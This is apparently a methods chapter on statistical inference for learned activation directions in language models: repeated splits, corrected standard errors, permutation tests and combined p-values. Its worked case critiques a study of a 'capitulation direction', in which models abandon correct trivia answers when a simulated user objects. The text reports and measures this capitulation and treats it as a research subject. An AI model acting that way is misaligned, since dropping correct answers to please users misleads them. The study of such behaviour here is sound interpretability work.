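Splitting the pool of 40 answers 100 times, with ten held out each time, produces 1,000 test predictions, but they all concern the same 40 answers, each held out about 25 times. The average score is therefore not equivalent to one from 1,000 different test examples, or even from 100 separate experiments. If the 40 answers happen to be easier than usual, that raises the scores across all the splits.

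A fixed direction with a true accuracy of 0.70 classifies 28 of 40 answers correctly on average, but in about one in nine pools of 40 answers it gets 32 or more right by luck. If it gets 32 right, the holdout scores from repeated splits vary around 0.80, and averaging over more splits brings the estimate closer to 0.80 rather than to the true 0.70.

### The variance of an average over splits

Let V be the variance of the score from one split, and C the covariance between the scores of two splits of the same pool. Both describe how the scores would vary if the researcher could collect a new pool each time. The sum of K scores has variance KV + K(K − 1)C, since there are K scores and K(K − 1) ordered pairs of different scores. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

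V/K + (K − 1)C/K

As K grows, the first term shrinks to zero and the second approaches C. The average would keep getting more precise only if C were zero. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, trace this result to a 2003 paper by Nadeau and Bengio and note that it holds for any fitting method and any score.

For a fixed direction with a true accuracy of 0.7, a single score on ten answers has variance V = 0.7 × 0.3/10 = 0.021. Once the pool of 40 answers is fixed, two random splits are independent, and both scores have the pool's accuracy as their expected value. Their covariance C therefore comes only from differences in accuracy between pools, so it equals the variance of accuracy on 40 answers, 0.21/40 = 0.00525. The correlation between the two scores, C/V, is 0.25, which is the share of the pool in each holdout set.

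The table compares the true standard error of the average, which is the square root of its variance, with the naive standard error. The naive one is the standard deviation of the scores across resplits (0.127 for a pool with 28 right) divided by √K.

| Splits | True standard error | Naive standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.092 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.078 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.074 | 0.013 |
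| 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.004 |
| No limit | 0.072 | 0 |

A single split has a standard error of 0.145, and averaging over 20 splits nearly halves it. Going from 20 splits to 1,000 lowers it by only another 0.005. More splits cannot lower it below 0.072, the standard error from scoring the fixed direction once on all 40 answers. Resplitting is useful only when some of the pool has to be used to fit the direction.

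### Correcting the standard error

With 100 resplits, the naive standard error is 0.127/10 = 0.013, which gives a 95% interval of 0.70 ± 0.025. If the researcher repeated the whole procedure with new pools, intervals made this way would contain the true accuracy only about a quarter of the time. Running more resplits makes this worse, since 10,000 would shrink the naive standard error to 0.0013.

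Nadeau and Bengio's correction adds a term that does not shrink as K grows. If s is the standard deviation of the scores across resplits, the corrected standard error is

s × √(1/K + n_test/n_train)

For the pool of 40, this is 0.127 × √(1/100 + 10/30) = 0.074, which is almost six times the naive figure and close to the true value in the table.

The correction works because s² underestimates V. Luck that all the splits share doesn't make their scores differ, so on average s² equals V − C. For a fixed direction, C is V × n_test/N, where N is the size of the pool, so V − C is V × n_train/N. Multiplying that by n_test/n_train gives C again. The square of the corrected standard error therefore averages

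(V − C)/K + C = V/K + (K − 1)C/K

which is exactly the variance of the average. This holds for any K from 2 upwards, and as K grows both sides approach C. In any one pool the correction can still be slightly off, because s also depends on which answers are in the pool.

Refitting the direction increases both V and C. V rises because vectors from different training sets have different true accuracies. Resplits of one pool also share most of their training examples, so a pool that produces a poor direction in one split tends to do so in the others, which raises C. Suppose the vectors' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.75 between resplits, and nothing else changes. The true standard error after 100 resplits then rises from 0.074 to 0.085, but the correction gives only 0.075.

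Refitting can also lower C because two vectors may misclassify different answers, so chance variation in the answers that both splits test affects their scores less similarly. The dependence between each split's training and holdout sets can raise or lower C. Nadeau and Bengio's correction omits these effects, so it is only approximate for a refitted direction, and probably too small if the directions vary a lot in quality.

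Correcting the standard error still makes a large difference in practice. Hamou and colleagues' 20 resplits of their data on brain surgery patients had a mean AUROC of 0.707 and a standard deviation of 0.041. The naive standard error of that mean is 0.009. With 142 test patients and 422 training patients, the corrected standard error is 0.025.

### Why the scores do not reveal the covariance

The correction assumes a value for C/V instead of estimating it from the scores. In 2004, Bengio and Grandvalet proved a limit on what estimation can achieve. As Eve and colleagues restate it, no estimator based on the errors from a single run of k-fold cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of their average for every distribution of the data. Nadeau and Bengio had a similar result for repeated random splits, but only for estimators that are linear or quadratic in the individual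 test losses.

For example, V might be 0.021 and C 0.00525, as for the fixed direction, or V might be 0.03575 and C 0.02. V − C is 0.01575 in both cases, so the scores have the same expected spread across resplits. But the average over very many resplits has a standard error of 0.072 in the first case and 0.141 in the second. The extra variance in the second case moves all the scores up or down together, so a researcher with one pool can't see it.

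The theorem still allows good estimates when the researcher knows something about C, as with a fixed direction. Researchers can also avoid its limits by repeating the whole experiment on several independent pools. Someone with only 40 answers can't do that, but Eve and colleagues could, because they drew small pools from large datasets.

### How much precision extra splits add

Eve and colleagues tested how much repeated splitting helps in practice. In each run, they drew a small pool of examples and split it many times, holding out 20% each time. They measured each fitted model's true performance on a separate set of at least 60,000 examples and subtracted it from the model's score on the held-out examples. They then averaged these differences over K splits and measured how much the average varied between runs.

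Their measure, the *sample gain*, is how many times larger a single split's test set would have to be for its error to vary as little as the average over K splits. If a researcher holds out ten examples and the gain is 5, the average varies as little as the error from one split with 50 test examples.

The experiments used simulated regression problems, microscope images of lymph-node tissue with or without cancer, and Yelp reviews with one to five stars. The table gives the gains on the simulated problems with 1,000 training examples, from 1,000 runs. Its first row gives K/(1 + 0.2(K − 1)), the value the variance formula implies for a predictor that never changes.

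| Method | 5 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed predictor (calculated) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Ridge regression | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Random features | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and ExtraTrees averages many randomised decision trees. Both behave almost exactly like a fixed predictor. Each split tests on a fifth of the pool, so their limit of about 5 corresponds to testing on the whole pool once.

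The random-features method fits a ridge regression to 50 random transformations of the inputs, drawn afresh for every fit. Its gain of about 15 is three times what the whole pool would seem to allow, because different fits make their largest errors on different examples. At one extreme, suppose every refitted direction classifies each answer correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the other directions. Then no answer is harder than any other, no pool is easier than another, and the average over many splits approaches 0.7 in every pool. At the other extreme, all directions misclassify the same 12 answers, and resplitting can only recover the pool's accuracy. The random-features method lies between the two, and its extra gain comes from averaging out the errors of individual fits.

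Computing a difference of means involves no randomness, and the resulting vectors are fairly similar across resplits, so the method is probably closer to ridge regression. When 10 of 40 answers are held out, testing on all 40 corresponds to a fourfold gain.

Retraining on the same split gives a smaller gain than resplitting. With 100 training examples, 20 random-features fits on one split gave a gain of 2.3, compared with 9.3 when each fit had its own split. For ridge regression, the gain from retraining was exactly 1 because every fit was identical.

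On the real datasets, 20 splits gave gains of 7.6 to 11.1 for tissue images with 400 training examples and 6.1 to 11.1 for reviews with 1,000. Each figure comes from only 50 runs. One of the two gains of 11.1 has a 95% interval of 7.9 to 16.7. Eve and colleagues checked intervals from 50 runs on simulated data and found that they contain the right value only about 90% of the time.

### Gains with 5 to 100 labels

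Eve and colleagues also repeated the simulations with 5 to 100 training examples, the usual range for learned directions. After 20 splits, the gains ranged from 2.2 to 10.5. They were lowest with 5 or 10 examples, where none exceeded 4.0. With so few examples, each example tested in one split strongly influences the fits in the other splits, which makes the scores more correlated. Even so, going from 5 to 20 splits multiplied the gain by 1.1 to 2.0 for every method and size.

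In simulations with 30 training examples, as in the pool of 40, the gain after 20 splits was 4.1 for ridge regression and 6.5 for random features. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the simulated data had five input features and no noise, whereas an activation has thousands of noisy entries. The gains were higher, between 8.1 and 20.6, in a test on tissue images with 24 for training and 6 for testing. But that test retrained all the weights of large image networks, which are likely to be far less stable than a difference of means when trained on so few examples.

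### What the sample gain leaves out

Eve and colleagues subtract each model's true performance from its score, so the sample gain excludes variation in the quality of the trained models. If a pool contains unrepresentative training examples and every direction fitted to it is poor, the gain does not change.

This omission can be large. In the experiments, the covariance between raw scores came mostly from differences in model quality, and removing those differences typically made it 10 to 1,000 times smaller. The simulations probably exaggerate this, because each run also drew a new regression problem of varying difficulty. Still, if model quality accounted for nine-tenths of a score's variance and resplitting averaged none of that out, a sample gain of 15 would reduce the total variance by only about 9%.

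Eve and colleagues' advice to "split repeatedly" is consistent with a standard error that stops falling at 0.072. Averaging over splits removes the variation due to which ten answers land in the holdout set, along with some of the erratic errors of individual fits. It does not remove the error due to which 40 answers were collected, because every split uses the same 40. Those answers may be unusually easy to classify, or unusually good examples to learn from.

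### How many splits to run

The naive standard error, s/√K, does correctly measure how far the average over K resplits is likely to be from the average over all possible splits of the same pool, because resplits of a fixed pool are independent draws from those splits. With 100 resplits of the pool of 40, it is about 0.013. This is small next to the 0.072 that comes from the pool, so more resplits would hardly improve the average.

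Estimating percentiles takes more resplits. If 5% of all possible splits score below some value, the share of resplits below it has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points with 100 resplits and 0.7 points with 1,000. A classifier based on a difference of means takes so little compute that 1,000 resplits is a sensible default.

Steering may be too expensive for that many. Eve and colleagues propose a statistic, the *redundancy*, for deciding when to stop:

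1. Run three splits, or five for a steadier reading.
2. For each pair of splits, find the examples that both held out.
3. Compute the correlation between the two models' losses on those examples.
4. Average over the pairs and multiply by the share of the pool in each holdout set.

If the measured redundancy is ω, the gain from K splits is roughly K/(1 + (K − 1)ω), ignoring the link between training and test sets. Further splits add little when ω is high, because the models fail on the same examples, but they could add much more when ω is low.

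Eve and colleagues tested the rule on 243 preregistered simulated configurations, running each 50 times. They divided the runs into three equal groups by their redundancy after three splits. In the group with the highest redundancy, no run came from a configuration whose gain reached 10 after 20 splits. Low redundancy was less informative, since only about a third of the runs in the lowest group came from configurations with a gain of 7 or more.

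The statistic is hard to use with 40 answers. Two holdout sets of ten share only 2.5 answers on average, and a correlation computed from right-or-wrong results on two or three answers is mostly noise. Eve and colleagues consider the statistic reliable above roughly 20 labels, but their simulations used squared errors, which carry more information than right-or-wrong results. The statistic also requires a loss for each example, so it doesn't work for AUROC. A researcher who can run 20 splits of a steering experiment may do better to run them all.

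### Which quantity the average estimates

The average over splits, like the score from a single split, measures the fitting procedure better than it measures a final direction fitted to the whole pool. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani proved this for cross-validation of linear regression in *Cross-validation* (2021). The cross-validation estimate is closer, in mean squared error, to the average error of models fitted to many other datasets than to the final model's error.

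How much this matters for a learned direction depends on how much the vectors differ in quality. The two quantities were nearly equal in the earlier equal-noise example, but they can differ much more when a few noisy dimensions dominate.

Bates and colleagues also found that the usual intervals from cross-validation are too narrow. In difficult cases the intervals missed the true error two to three times as often as they should, so a nominal 90% interval could miss 20% to 30% of the time. Their remedy, nested cross-validation, kept coverage close to the stated level. Its inner loop measures error, whereas the inner loop in nested layer selection chooses a layer. The researcher sets one fold aside, runs cross-validation on the others, and compares the estimate with the average error on that fold. The squared gap between the two, minus the part due to chance in the fold, shows how far off cross-validation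 tends to be.

*Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) tested the method on Cox models, which predict the time until an event such as death. Ordinary intervals were again too narrow, while those from nested cross-validation reached their stated coverage. Reaching it took many repetitions when there were more predictors than observations, as there almost always are for learned directions. The nested estimate is also a difference between two noisy quantities, so it could be far off with only 40 answers.

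### Large-sample intervals for repeated splits

Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proves a central limit theorem for averages over splits. The target is the average true performance of the models actually fitted, so it also leaves out variation in model quality. As the pool grows, the error in estimating this target approximately follows a normal distribution. The main condition is that the fitted model converges to some limit as the data grow. The limit doesn't have to be the best model, and the model can approach it at any speed.

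Suppose that each of M splits tests a share π of the pool. In the limit, the variance of the average is then the variance from testing on the whole pool once, multiplied by

(1/π + M − 1)/M

For 100 resplits with a quarter of the pool held out, this factor is 1.03, and an accuracy of 0.7 has a standard error of √(1.03 × 0.21/40) = 0.074. For k-fold cross-validation, the factor is 1 even without repetition, because every example is in a test set equally often. In theory, one round of four-fold cross-validation, which takes four fits, is therefore as precise as an unlimited number of random resplits. Fava recommends using few folds and repeating them as many times as computing time allows.

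Repeating the split mainly improves reproducibility. If two researchers each split the same pool of 40 answers once, the difference between their scores for a fixed direction has a standard deviation of 0.18, and one may find a significant result where the other doesn't. With 100 resplits each, the standard deviation falls to 0.018. Fava gives a way to measure whether a given number of repetitions is enough to make a p-value reproducible. But the researchers' agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because they share the pool. If its 40 answers are unusually easy, both will overestimate how well the direction works.

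### Comparing two methods

Fava's ordinary confidence intervals can contain the true difference between two models less often than their stated rate. If both models approach the same predictions as the data grow, most of the noise in their scores cancels, and the small difference that remains no longer follows a bell curve. This can happen when a probe has nothing to learn and the researcher compares it with a baseline that always predicts the average outcome, which is when a reliable interval matters most. Fava's alternative keeps the differences from the individual splits separate, estimates how they vary together, and tests whether at least one of the fitted models beats the baseline. A permutation test, which refits the direction to shuffled labels, can check whether a result could be due to chance without relying on large-sample theory.

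Nadeau and Bengio's correction also applies to comparisons between two methods, where s is the standard deviation of the difference in their scores. Suppose a linear probe beats a difference of means by 0.08 on average over 100 resplits of the pool of 40, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10. The corrected standard error is 0.059, so the lead is not significant at the 5% level, which would require a lead of about 0.12. Even an unlimited number of resplits would barely lower that threshold.

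Eve and colleagues applied this test to pairs of image networks, using up to 20 splits. A much larger experiment had shown a real difference in 14 of the comparisons, but in nine of those, the test with 20 splits missed the difference in all 50 runs. With 400 or 640 training images, the average score over 20 splits ranked the weakest network last in every run, but the test found its deficit significant in at most about a third of runs. So a researcher may well pick the better method from the averages without being able to show that it is better.

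More splits can also change which method appears to be ahead. On the Yelp reviews with 3,000 training examples, the language model XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT on most individual splits, but it sometimes failed to learn, which pulled its mean below BERT's. A single split would usually miss these failures. It put BERT ahead in 24% of runs, compared with 56% for the average over 20 splits. Reporting only the mean, however, would hide that XLM-RoBERTa usually wins.

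### Why the theory is weak support at 40 examples

Fava's theorem applies as the pool grows and the number of folds stays fixed, so it doesn't cover leave-one-out. Fava also warns that the approximation may be poor when the number of folds is large relative to the sample. A bigger concern for learned directions is the theorem's condition that the fitted model stabilizes. In the earlier equal-noise example, vectors fitted to 15 answers per class were still far from the true direction, so the effects of refitting, which the theorem treats as negligible, may not be small.

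Fava's formula and Nadeau and Bengio's correction both give 0.074 for the pool of 40. That agreement is weak evidence that 0.074 is right for a refitted direction, because both calculations leave out how the scores depend on the training set.

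## Testing whether a direction beats chance

All resplits draw on the same pool, so a pool that happens to favor the direction raises their scores together. If 78 of 100 resplits score above 0.5, the other 22% is therefore not a p-value. To judge the result, a researcher needs to know what scores the same procedure would give on this pool if there were nothing to find.

### Why the share of good splits is not a p-value

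If a fixed direction classifies 22 of the 40 answers correctly, that is hardly evidence that it works, because guessing does at least that well 32% of the time. If the researcher holds out ten answers at random, the direction scores above 0.5 on about half of all possible splits. If the researcher holds out 39, it scores above 0.5 on every split, because at least 21 of the 39 are right. Holding out more answers therefore roughly doubles the share of splits above 0.5 without adding any evidence that the direction works.

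The share of splits on which a direction scores above 0.5 can also make a result look weaker than it is. Suppose a fixed direction is right on 26 of the 40 answers. With ten answers held out, it scores above 0.5 on 78% of splits. The remaining 22% is more than five times the p-value, which is the 4% chance of getting 26 or more right by guessing. The share depends heavily on how much the scores vary between splits, and so on the size of the holdout set. Running more resplits only makes the estimate of the share more precise.

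### The permutation test

A permutation test breaks the link between activations and labels and then repeats the whole analysis. For the pool of 40 answers, the steps are:

1. Run the full procedure on the true labels, including every resplit and every choice of layer or cut-off, and record the average score.
2. Shuffle the 40 labels among the answers, so that 20 random answers now count as honest and 20 as dishonest.
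3. Run the full procedure again on the shuffled labels and record the average score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled averages.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled averages at least as high as the true one)/(B + 1).

The shuffled averages form the permutation null. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the true labelling's average is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 averages. A shuffled labelling can also match the activations by chance across the whole pool, in which case all its resplits score well together. The null includes this luck, which the share of good splits ignores. For a fixed direction that classifies half the answers as honest, the shuffled averages have a standard deviation of about 0.08, six times the naive standard error of 0.013 from 100 resplits.

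The test doesn't require chance to be 0.5 either. Austin and colleagues' leave-one-out logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.23 on random data, and shuffled runs of the same procedure would show the same bias.

The 1 in the formula counts the true labelling. Without it, a score that no shuffle reached would have a p-value of zero, although a few hundred shuffles can't show that a result is impossible. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), most published permutation p-values are too low by about 1/B. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, one of which is that no labelling is repeated. There are 138 billion ways to label 20 of 40 answers as honest, so repeats are very unlikely here.

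The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, and one shuffle that matches the true score raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 0.001.

This test is computationally feasible for a classifier. Choosing among 32 layers inside each of 100 resplits took 16,000 differences of means, so 999 shuffles take about 16 million, each computed from a few dozen stored vectors. The researcher can save time by running only ten resplits per labelling. The p-value stays valid as long as the true labels also get ten resplits, but the noisier averages make a real effect harder to detect.

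Skipping part of the procedure in the shuffled runs is a more serious shortcut. If the researcher picks the best layer using the true labels and then runs every shuffle at that layer, only the true score benefits from the choice, so the p-value is too small.

A few shuffles can also help check for bugs. In *Intention Collapse*, probes retrained on shuffled labels scored close to chance, which suggests that no test labels had leaked into training. But an average near 0.5 doesn't show how much individual shuffled scores vary, and they can vary widely when a test set has few examples of one class.

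### Shuffling within questions and pairs

The test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, every shuffled labelling is as likely as the true one. Unrestricted shuffling breaks this assumption when examples come in groups. Suppose a model gives in to objections mostly on obscure questions. Shuffling labels across all questions would remove this pattern, so a direction that only separates obscure questions from familiar ones would score higher on the true labels than on the shuffled ones.

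In their work on two small models, Aamir and Bin Adil therefore shuffled outcomes only among conversations about the same question. If a model gave in once and held its answer three times on a question, every shuffle kept one "gave in" label and three "held" labels, and changed only which conversation had which label. They did this 20 times, and each time they reran their whole cross-validation, which held out one question at a time.

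A pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions shows why such checks are necessary. On its own training data, a difference of means reached an AUROC of 0.81, and it scored between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer. On held-out questions, its AUROC fell to 0.53, within the range of the shuffled scores. With the full data, the best held-out scores were 0.58 for a Qwen model and 0.55 for a Llama model.

For contrast pairs, the researcher tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels. A very small set of pairs can't give a low p-value. Five pairs allow only 32 labellings. Swapping every label also reverses the fitted direction, which leaves the scores unchanged, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

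### The maximum statistic

When a researcher scans many layers and reports the best score, the null distribution should also consist of best scores. For each shuffle, the researcher scores every layer with the same shuffled labels and keeps only the highest score. The p-value comes from comparing the best score under the original labels with these maxima.

Comparing the best layer's score with the maximum score across layers in each label shuffle corrects for picking the best of many layers, without requiring an estimate of how similar the layers are. If neighbouring layers misclassify the same answers, they also do so under shuffled labels, so the maxima rise less than they would for independent layers. The 95th percentile of these maxima can also serve as a single threshold for all layers. If no layer carries any information, the chance that any layer exceeds it is about 5%.

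### A capitulation direction in eight models

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) extended their search to eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions from a set of 568, and a simulated user then objected in one of four styles, such as plain doubt or an appeal to authority. A *flip* means the model dropped a correct answer and committed to a wrong one, and a *hold* means it kept the correct answer.

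As in the earlier study, they compared flips and holds only within questions that had produced both, which left 17 to 84 matched questions per model. They scored each question's conversations with a direction refitted on all the other questions, then computed one AUROC from all the scores. This involves no random splits, which rules out a lucky split as the explanation for the result but not a lucky pool.

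Before collecting data, they decided that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 that also exceeded the mean of 20 within-question shuffles by two standard deviations. The last column of the table adds a rough correction for choosing the best layer. It assumes that shuffled scores are normally distributed around 0.5. It also treats the layers as independent, which makes the correction stricter than necessary.

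| Model | Matched questions | AUROC at best layer | Threshold from shuffles | Rough threshold for best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | 0.68 |
| Llama 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | 0.65 |
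| Llama 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | 0.65 |

As the paper describes it, the shuffled null for these directions does not correct for the choice of layer. The AUROC comes from the best layer, but the threshold is "pointwise", meaning that it applies to one position at a time. The null means in the earlier study, 0.504 and 0.487, fit this reading, because picking the best of 16 or 28 layers in each shuffle should usually give a mean above 0.5.

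The three largest models clear even the strict threshold, so the missing correction makes little difference to whether they beat chance. Llama 1B no longer clears it, and three other small models do so only narrowly. Twenty shuffles are also too few to decide close results. Changing the order in which Aamir and Bin Adil's code processed the questions moved thresholds by up to 0.02. Llama 1B cleared its published threshold by only 0.010, and Qwen 0.5B missed its own by only 0.008.

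The choice of layer matters more for the 0.70 bar, which Llama 8B cleared by only 0.010. If its 32 layers were equally good, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.9, picking the best layer would inflate the AUROC by about 0.03. Choosing the layer each time without using the held-out question would show whether the direction still clears the bar.

As a positive control, they ran the same analysis to separate conversations with an objection from those without one, and it scored 1.000 in every model. They conclude that in the smaller models that failed, the signal is absent rather than missed by the analysis. But an objection is about as easy to detect as any signal they could have chosen, so the control doesn't show that 60 or 80 questions are enough to recover a subtle one.

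### Scanning up to 1,920 attention heads

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked for the direction in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For this search they did use the maximum statistic, with 200 shuffles over 336 to 1,920 heads per model.

The smallest model's result shows why the correction was needed. Its best head had an AUROC of 0.742, above 0.70, but the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima was also 0.742. The best heads of Qwen 7B, Qwen 14B and Llama 8B exceeded their corrected thresholds by 0.015 to 0.019. Qwen 3B's best head exceeded its threshold by 0.006, and the three heads that passed were in layers 2, 29 and 35. Qwen 3B's result is weak evidence, because even if none of the eight models had any signal, the chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5% level is about one in three.

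Each head also had to exceed the mean of its own shuffled scores by two standard deviations. The best head of Qwen 7B had an AUROC of 0.840, which passed the corrected threshold of 0.821 for all 784 heads together but fell short of the 0.924 that this rule required. The three largest models failed the official head test because of this rule. Aamir and Bin Adil blame heavy-tailed null distributions and advise others to drop the rule.

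Even without it, 0.840 is only 1.6 standard deviations above chance for that head if its shuffled scores averaged 0.5, which would make their standard deviation about 0.21. Heads whose scores vary this much can also set the threshold for all the others. A fairer scan would divide each head's distance from its shuffled mean by the standard deviation of its shuffled scores before taking the maximum.

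Some of the signal may come from the wording of the objections. Each question had only one conversation per style, so a flip and a hold on the same question always involved different styles. If one style causes more flips, a direction that tracks its wording can beat the within-question null. In Qwen 7B, 57% of the heads in the first layer, where the text has had very little processing, exceeded their own thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third of the network.

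Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether a direction reflected giving in rather than style by fitting a separate direction for each style. All 46 cosines between these directions were positive, as expected if they reflected giving in. However, the directions for different styles used the same questions without matching them, so questions on which a model often gives in could also have made the directions similar.

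### Does a higher AUROC predict a causal effect?

A direction can carry information about a behaviour without the model using it. To test whether each model used its direction, Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction from the activations at every layer (an ablation) and measured how often the model flipped on questions held out from fitting.

| Model | AUROC | Flip rate before ablation | Change in percentage points, with 95% interval |
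|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

The result for Qwen 7B is fairly strong evidence of a causal effect in that model. Its interval implies a p-value of about 0.008, or 0.024 after multiplying by three to correct for testing three models. Choosing the layer could not have inflated the result, because the ablation used new questions.

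They also claim that the further a direction's AUROC is above the 0.70 threshold, the more likely it is that removing the direction changes behaviour. The evidence for this is much weaker, because it comes from three models and the effects don't rise steadily with AUROC. If AUROC and effect were unrelated, the model with the highest AUROC would still show the largest reduction one time in three.

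The two Qwen results aren't clearly different either. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, and the gap of 2.7 points between the models is about one standard error. Llama 8B does differ from Qwen 7B, but it belongs to another model family. It also produced repetitive text in 13% of conversations during the ablation test, with or without the direction.

It is also unclear whether the directions differ in quality, because the paper gives no intervals for the AUROCs. If the AUROCs for Qwen 7B and Llama 8B are about as noisy as their shuffled scores, the difference of 0.068 between them is only about one standard error. Qwen 14B, with an AUROC of 0.720, could have been a fourth test. Aamir and Bin Adil predict that ablation would have no effect on that model, but their spending limit prevented them from running it.

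### The p-value lottery

Instead of shuffling labels, a researcher might compute a p-value from one holdout set, as in the earlier coin-tossing example. That p-value depends on the split. For example, the fixed direction that is right on 28 of 40 answers can give very different p-values depending on which ten answers the researcher randomly holds out.

| Score on ten held-out answers | p-value from that split | Share of all possible splits |
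|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 9.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.055 | 24.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 30.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 22.0% |
| 0.5 or less | 0.62 or more | 11.8% |

About one split in nine gives a result that is significant at the 5% level. Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2008), in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*, call this sensitivity to the choice of split a "p-value lottery". They studied regressions with more variables than observations, in which researchers use half the data to select variables and the other half to test them. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014), a guide to methods and software for such data, describes this sensitivity as a major problem with using a single split.

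Their remedy is to split many times and combine the p-values. The simplest way to combine them is to double their median. Suppose five splits of the pool give scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The p-values are 0.011, 0.055, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.38, so the median is 0.17 and the combined p-value is 0.34.

The doubling makes the rule valid however strongly the splits depend on one another. The combined p-value is 0.05 or less only if at least half of the splits have p-values of 0.025 or less. If there is no real effect, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of such a p-value, so on average at most 2.5% of the splits have one. At least half of the splits can therefore have one in at most 5% of pools, because otherwise the average would exceed 2.5%.

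The same argument works for other percentiles. A researcher can take the 10th percentile of the p-values and multiply it by 10, but must choose the percentile in advance. Meinshausen and colleagues prefer a version that searches for the best percentile from the 5th upwards and multiplies the result by about 4 to correct for the search. Over all possible splits in the table, this gives 0.38, slightly worse than the 0.34 from twice the median.

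In their simulations, combining 50 splits produced far fewer false discoveries than a single split and usually found slightly more of the real effects. They also searched 195 short DNA patterns for ones that predict where a protein binds, and found one with the combined test but none with a single split. *Two-Sample Testing in High-Dimensional Models* (2012) applies the same approach to testing whether two samples differ, which is closer to comparing two classes of activations.

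### When to stop resplitting

Combined p-values and average scores still vary a little between researchers who use different random splits. Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, give a rule for how many splits are enough. The researcher chooses a tolerance ξ, the largest acceptable difference between the results of two people who analyse the same data, and a probability β of exceeding it.

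If the scores have a standard deviation of s, the average of g resplits has variance s²/g, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2s²/g. For β = 0.05, the researcher keeps adding resplits until

s²/g ≤ ½(ξ/1.96)²

and recalculates s after each one. For the pool of 40, where s is about 0.127, a tolerance of 0.015 takes about 550 resplits and a tolerance of 0.01 about 1,240. Halving the tolerance always quadruples the number. Ritzwoller and Romano recommend starting with at least ten splits, so that the estimate of s isn't too poor, and choosing a tolerance that requires more than 500, because the stated probability is then accurate.

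They applied the rule to three economic experiments, averaging p-values instead of scores. One experiment tested whether information about jobs helped 890 trainees in India stay employed, and whether the effect was significant could depend on the choice of split. The average number of rounds of splitting needed under the rule ranged from about 860 to 2,800, depending on the experiment. Two independent runs then agreed within the tolerance about 95% of the time, as intended. For a median p-value, the researcher has to estimate the variance with a bootstrap.

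The guarantee holds only for the data at hand. Like Fava's measure of reproducibility, it concerns whether researchers using the same data agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer. It also doesn't stop anyone from repeating the whole analysis until they like the result, although doing so takes more work and gains them less.

### Combined p-values against the permutation test

Rules such as doubling the median p-value have to hold for the worst possible dependence between splits, so they are usually much too cautious, as Fava also notes. *Finite Sample Hypothesis Tests for Stacked Estimating Equations* (2019) describes 100,000 simulations with no real effect. Meinshausen and colleagues' method reported an effect in 12 of them, while a test with an actual error rate of 5% would have reported one in about 5,000.

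On small pools, this caution can hide a real effect. For the fixed direction that is right on 28 of 40 answers (14 in each class), the median p-value over all splits is 0.17, so the combined p-value is twice that, 0.34, however many resplits the researcher runs. A permutation test of the direction's average score gives 0.013. The results differ because each split's p-value uses only ten answers, and taking the median doesn't add up the evidence across splits. The average score uses all 40 answers, and shuffling shows how much that average varies by chance.

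With ten answers held out in each split, the direction must be right on 34 of the 40 answers for twice the median p-value to reach the 5% level. The permutation test needs about 27. If the true accuracy is 0.75, the permutation test therefore detects the direction in about 90% of pools, and twice the median p-value detects it in about 10%. These figures assume a fixed direction. Refitting the direction would change them, but each split's p-value would still come from only ten answers.

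The permutation test is the better choice for classifiers, which take little compute to refit. For steering, 999 shuffles with 100 resplits per shuffle and ten answers per resplit would take about a million steered answers. A researcher who can generate only 1,000 could keep ten answers per resplit and run five resplits for the true labels and five for each of 19 shuffles. If the true labels gave the highest average, the p-value would be 0.05.

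## What resplitting cannot detect and when a separate holdout set is better

Resplitting and permutation tests both treat the examples in a pool as independent. If some examples are near-copies of others, a direction can score well on almost every split because the holdout set contains near-copies of training examples, and an ordinary permutation test will give a significant result.

### Near-copies on both sides of a split

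The two texts of a contrast pair share most of their words, paraphrases of a template share a scenario, and each step of a conversation builds on the steps before it. When a researcher splits such data row by row, most held-out examples are closely related to an example in the training set.

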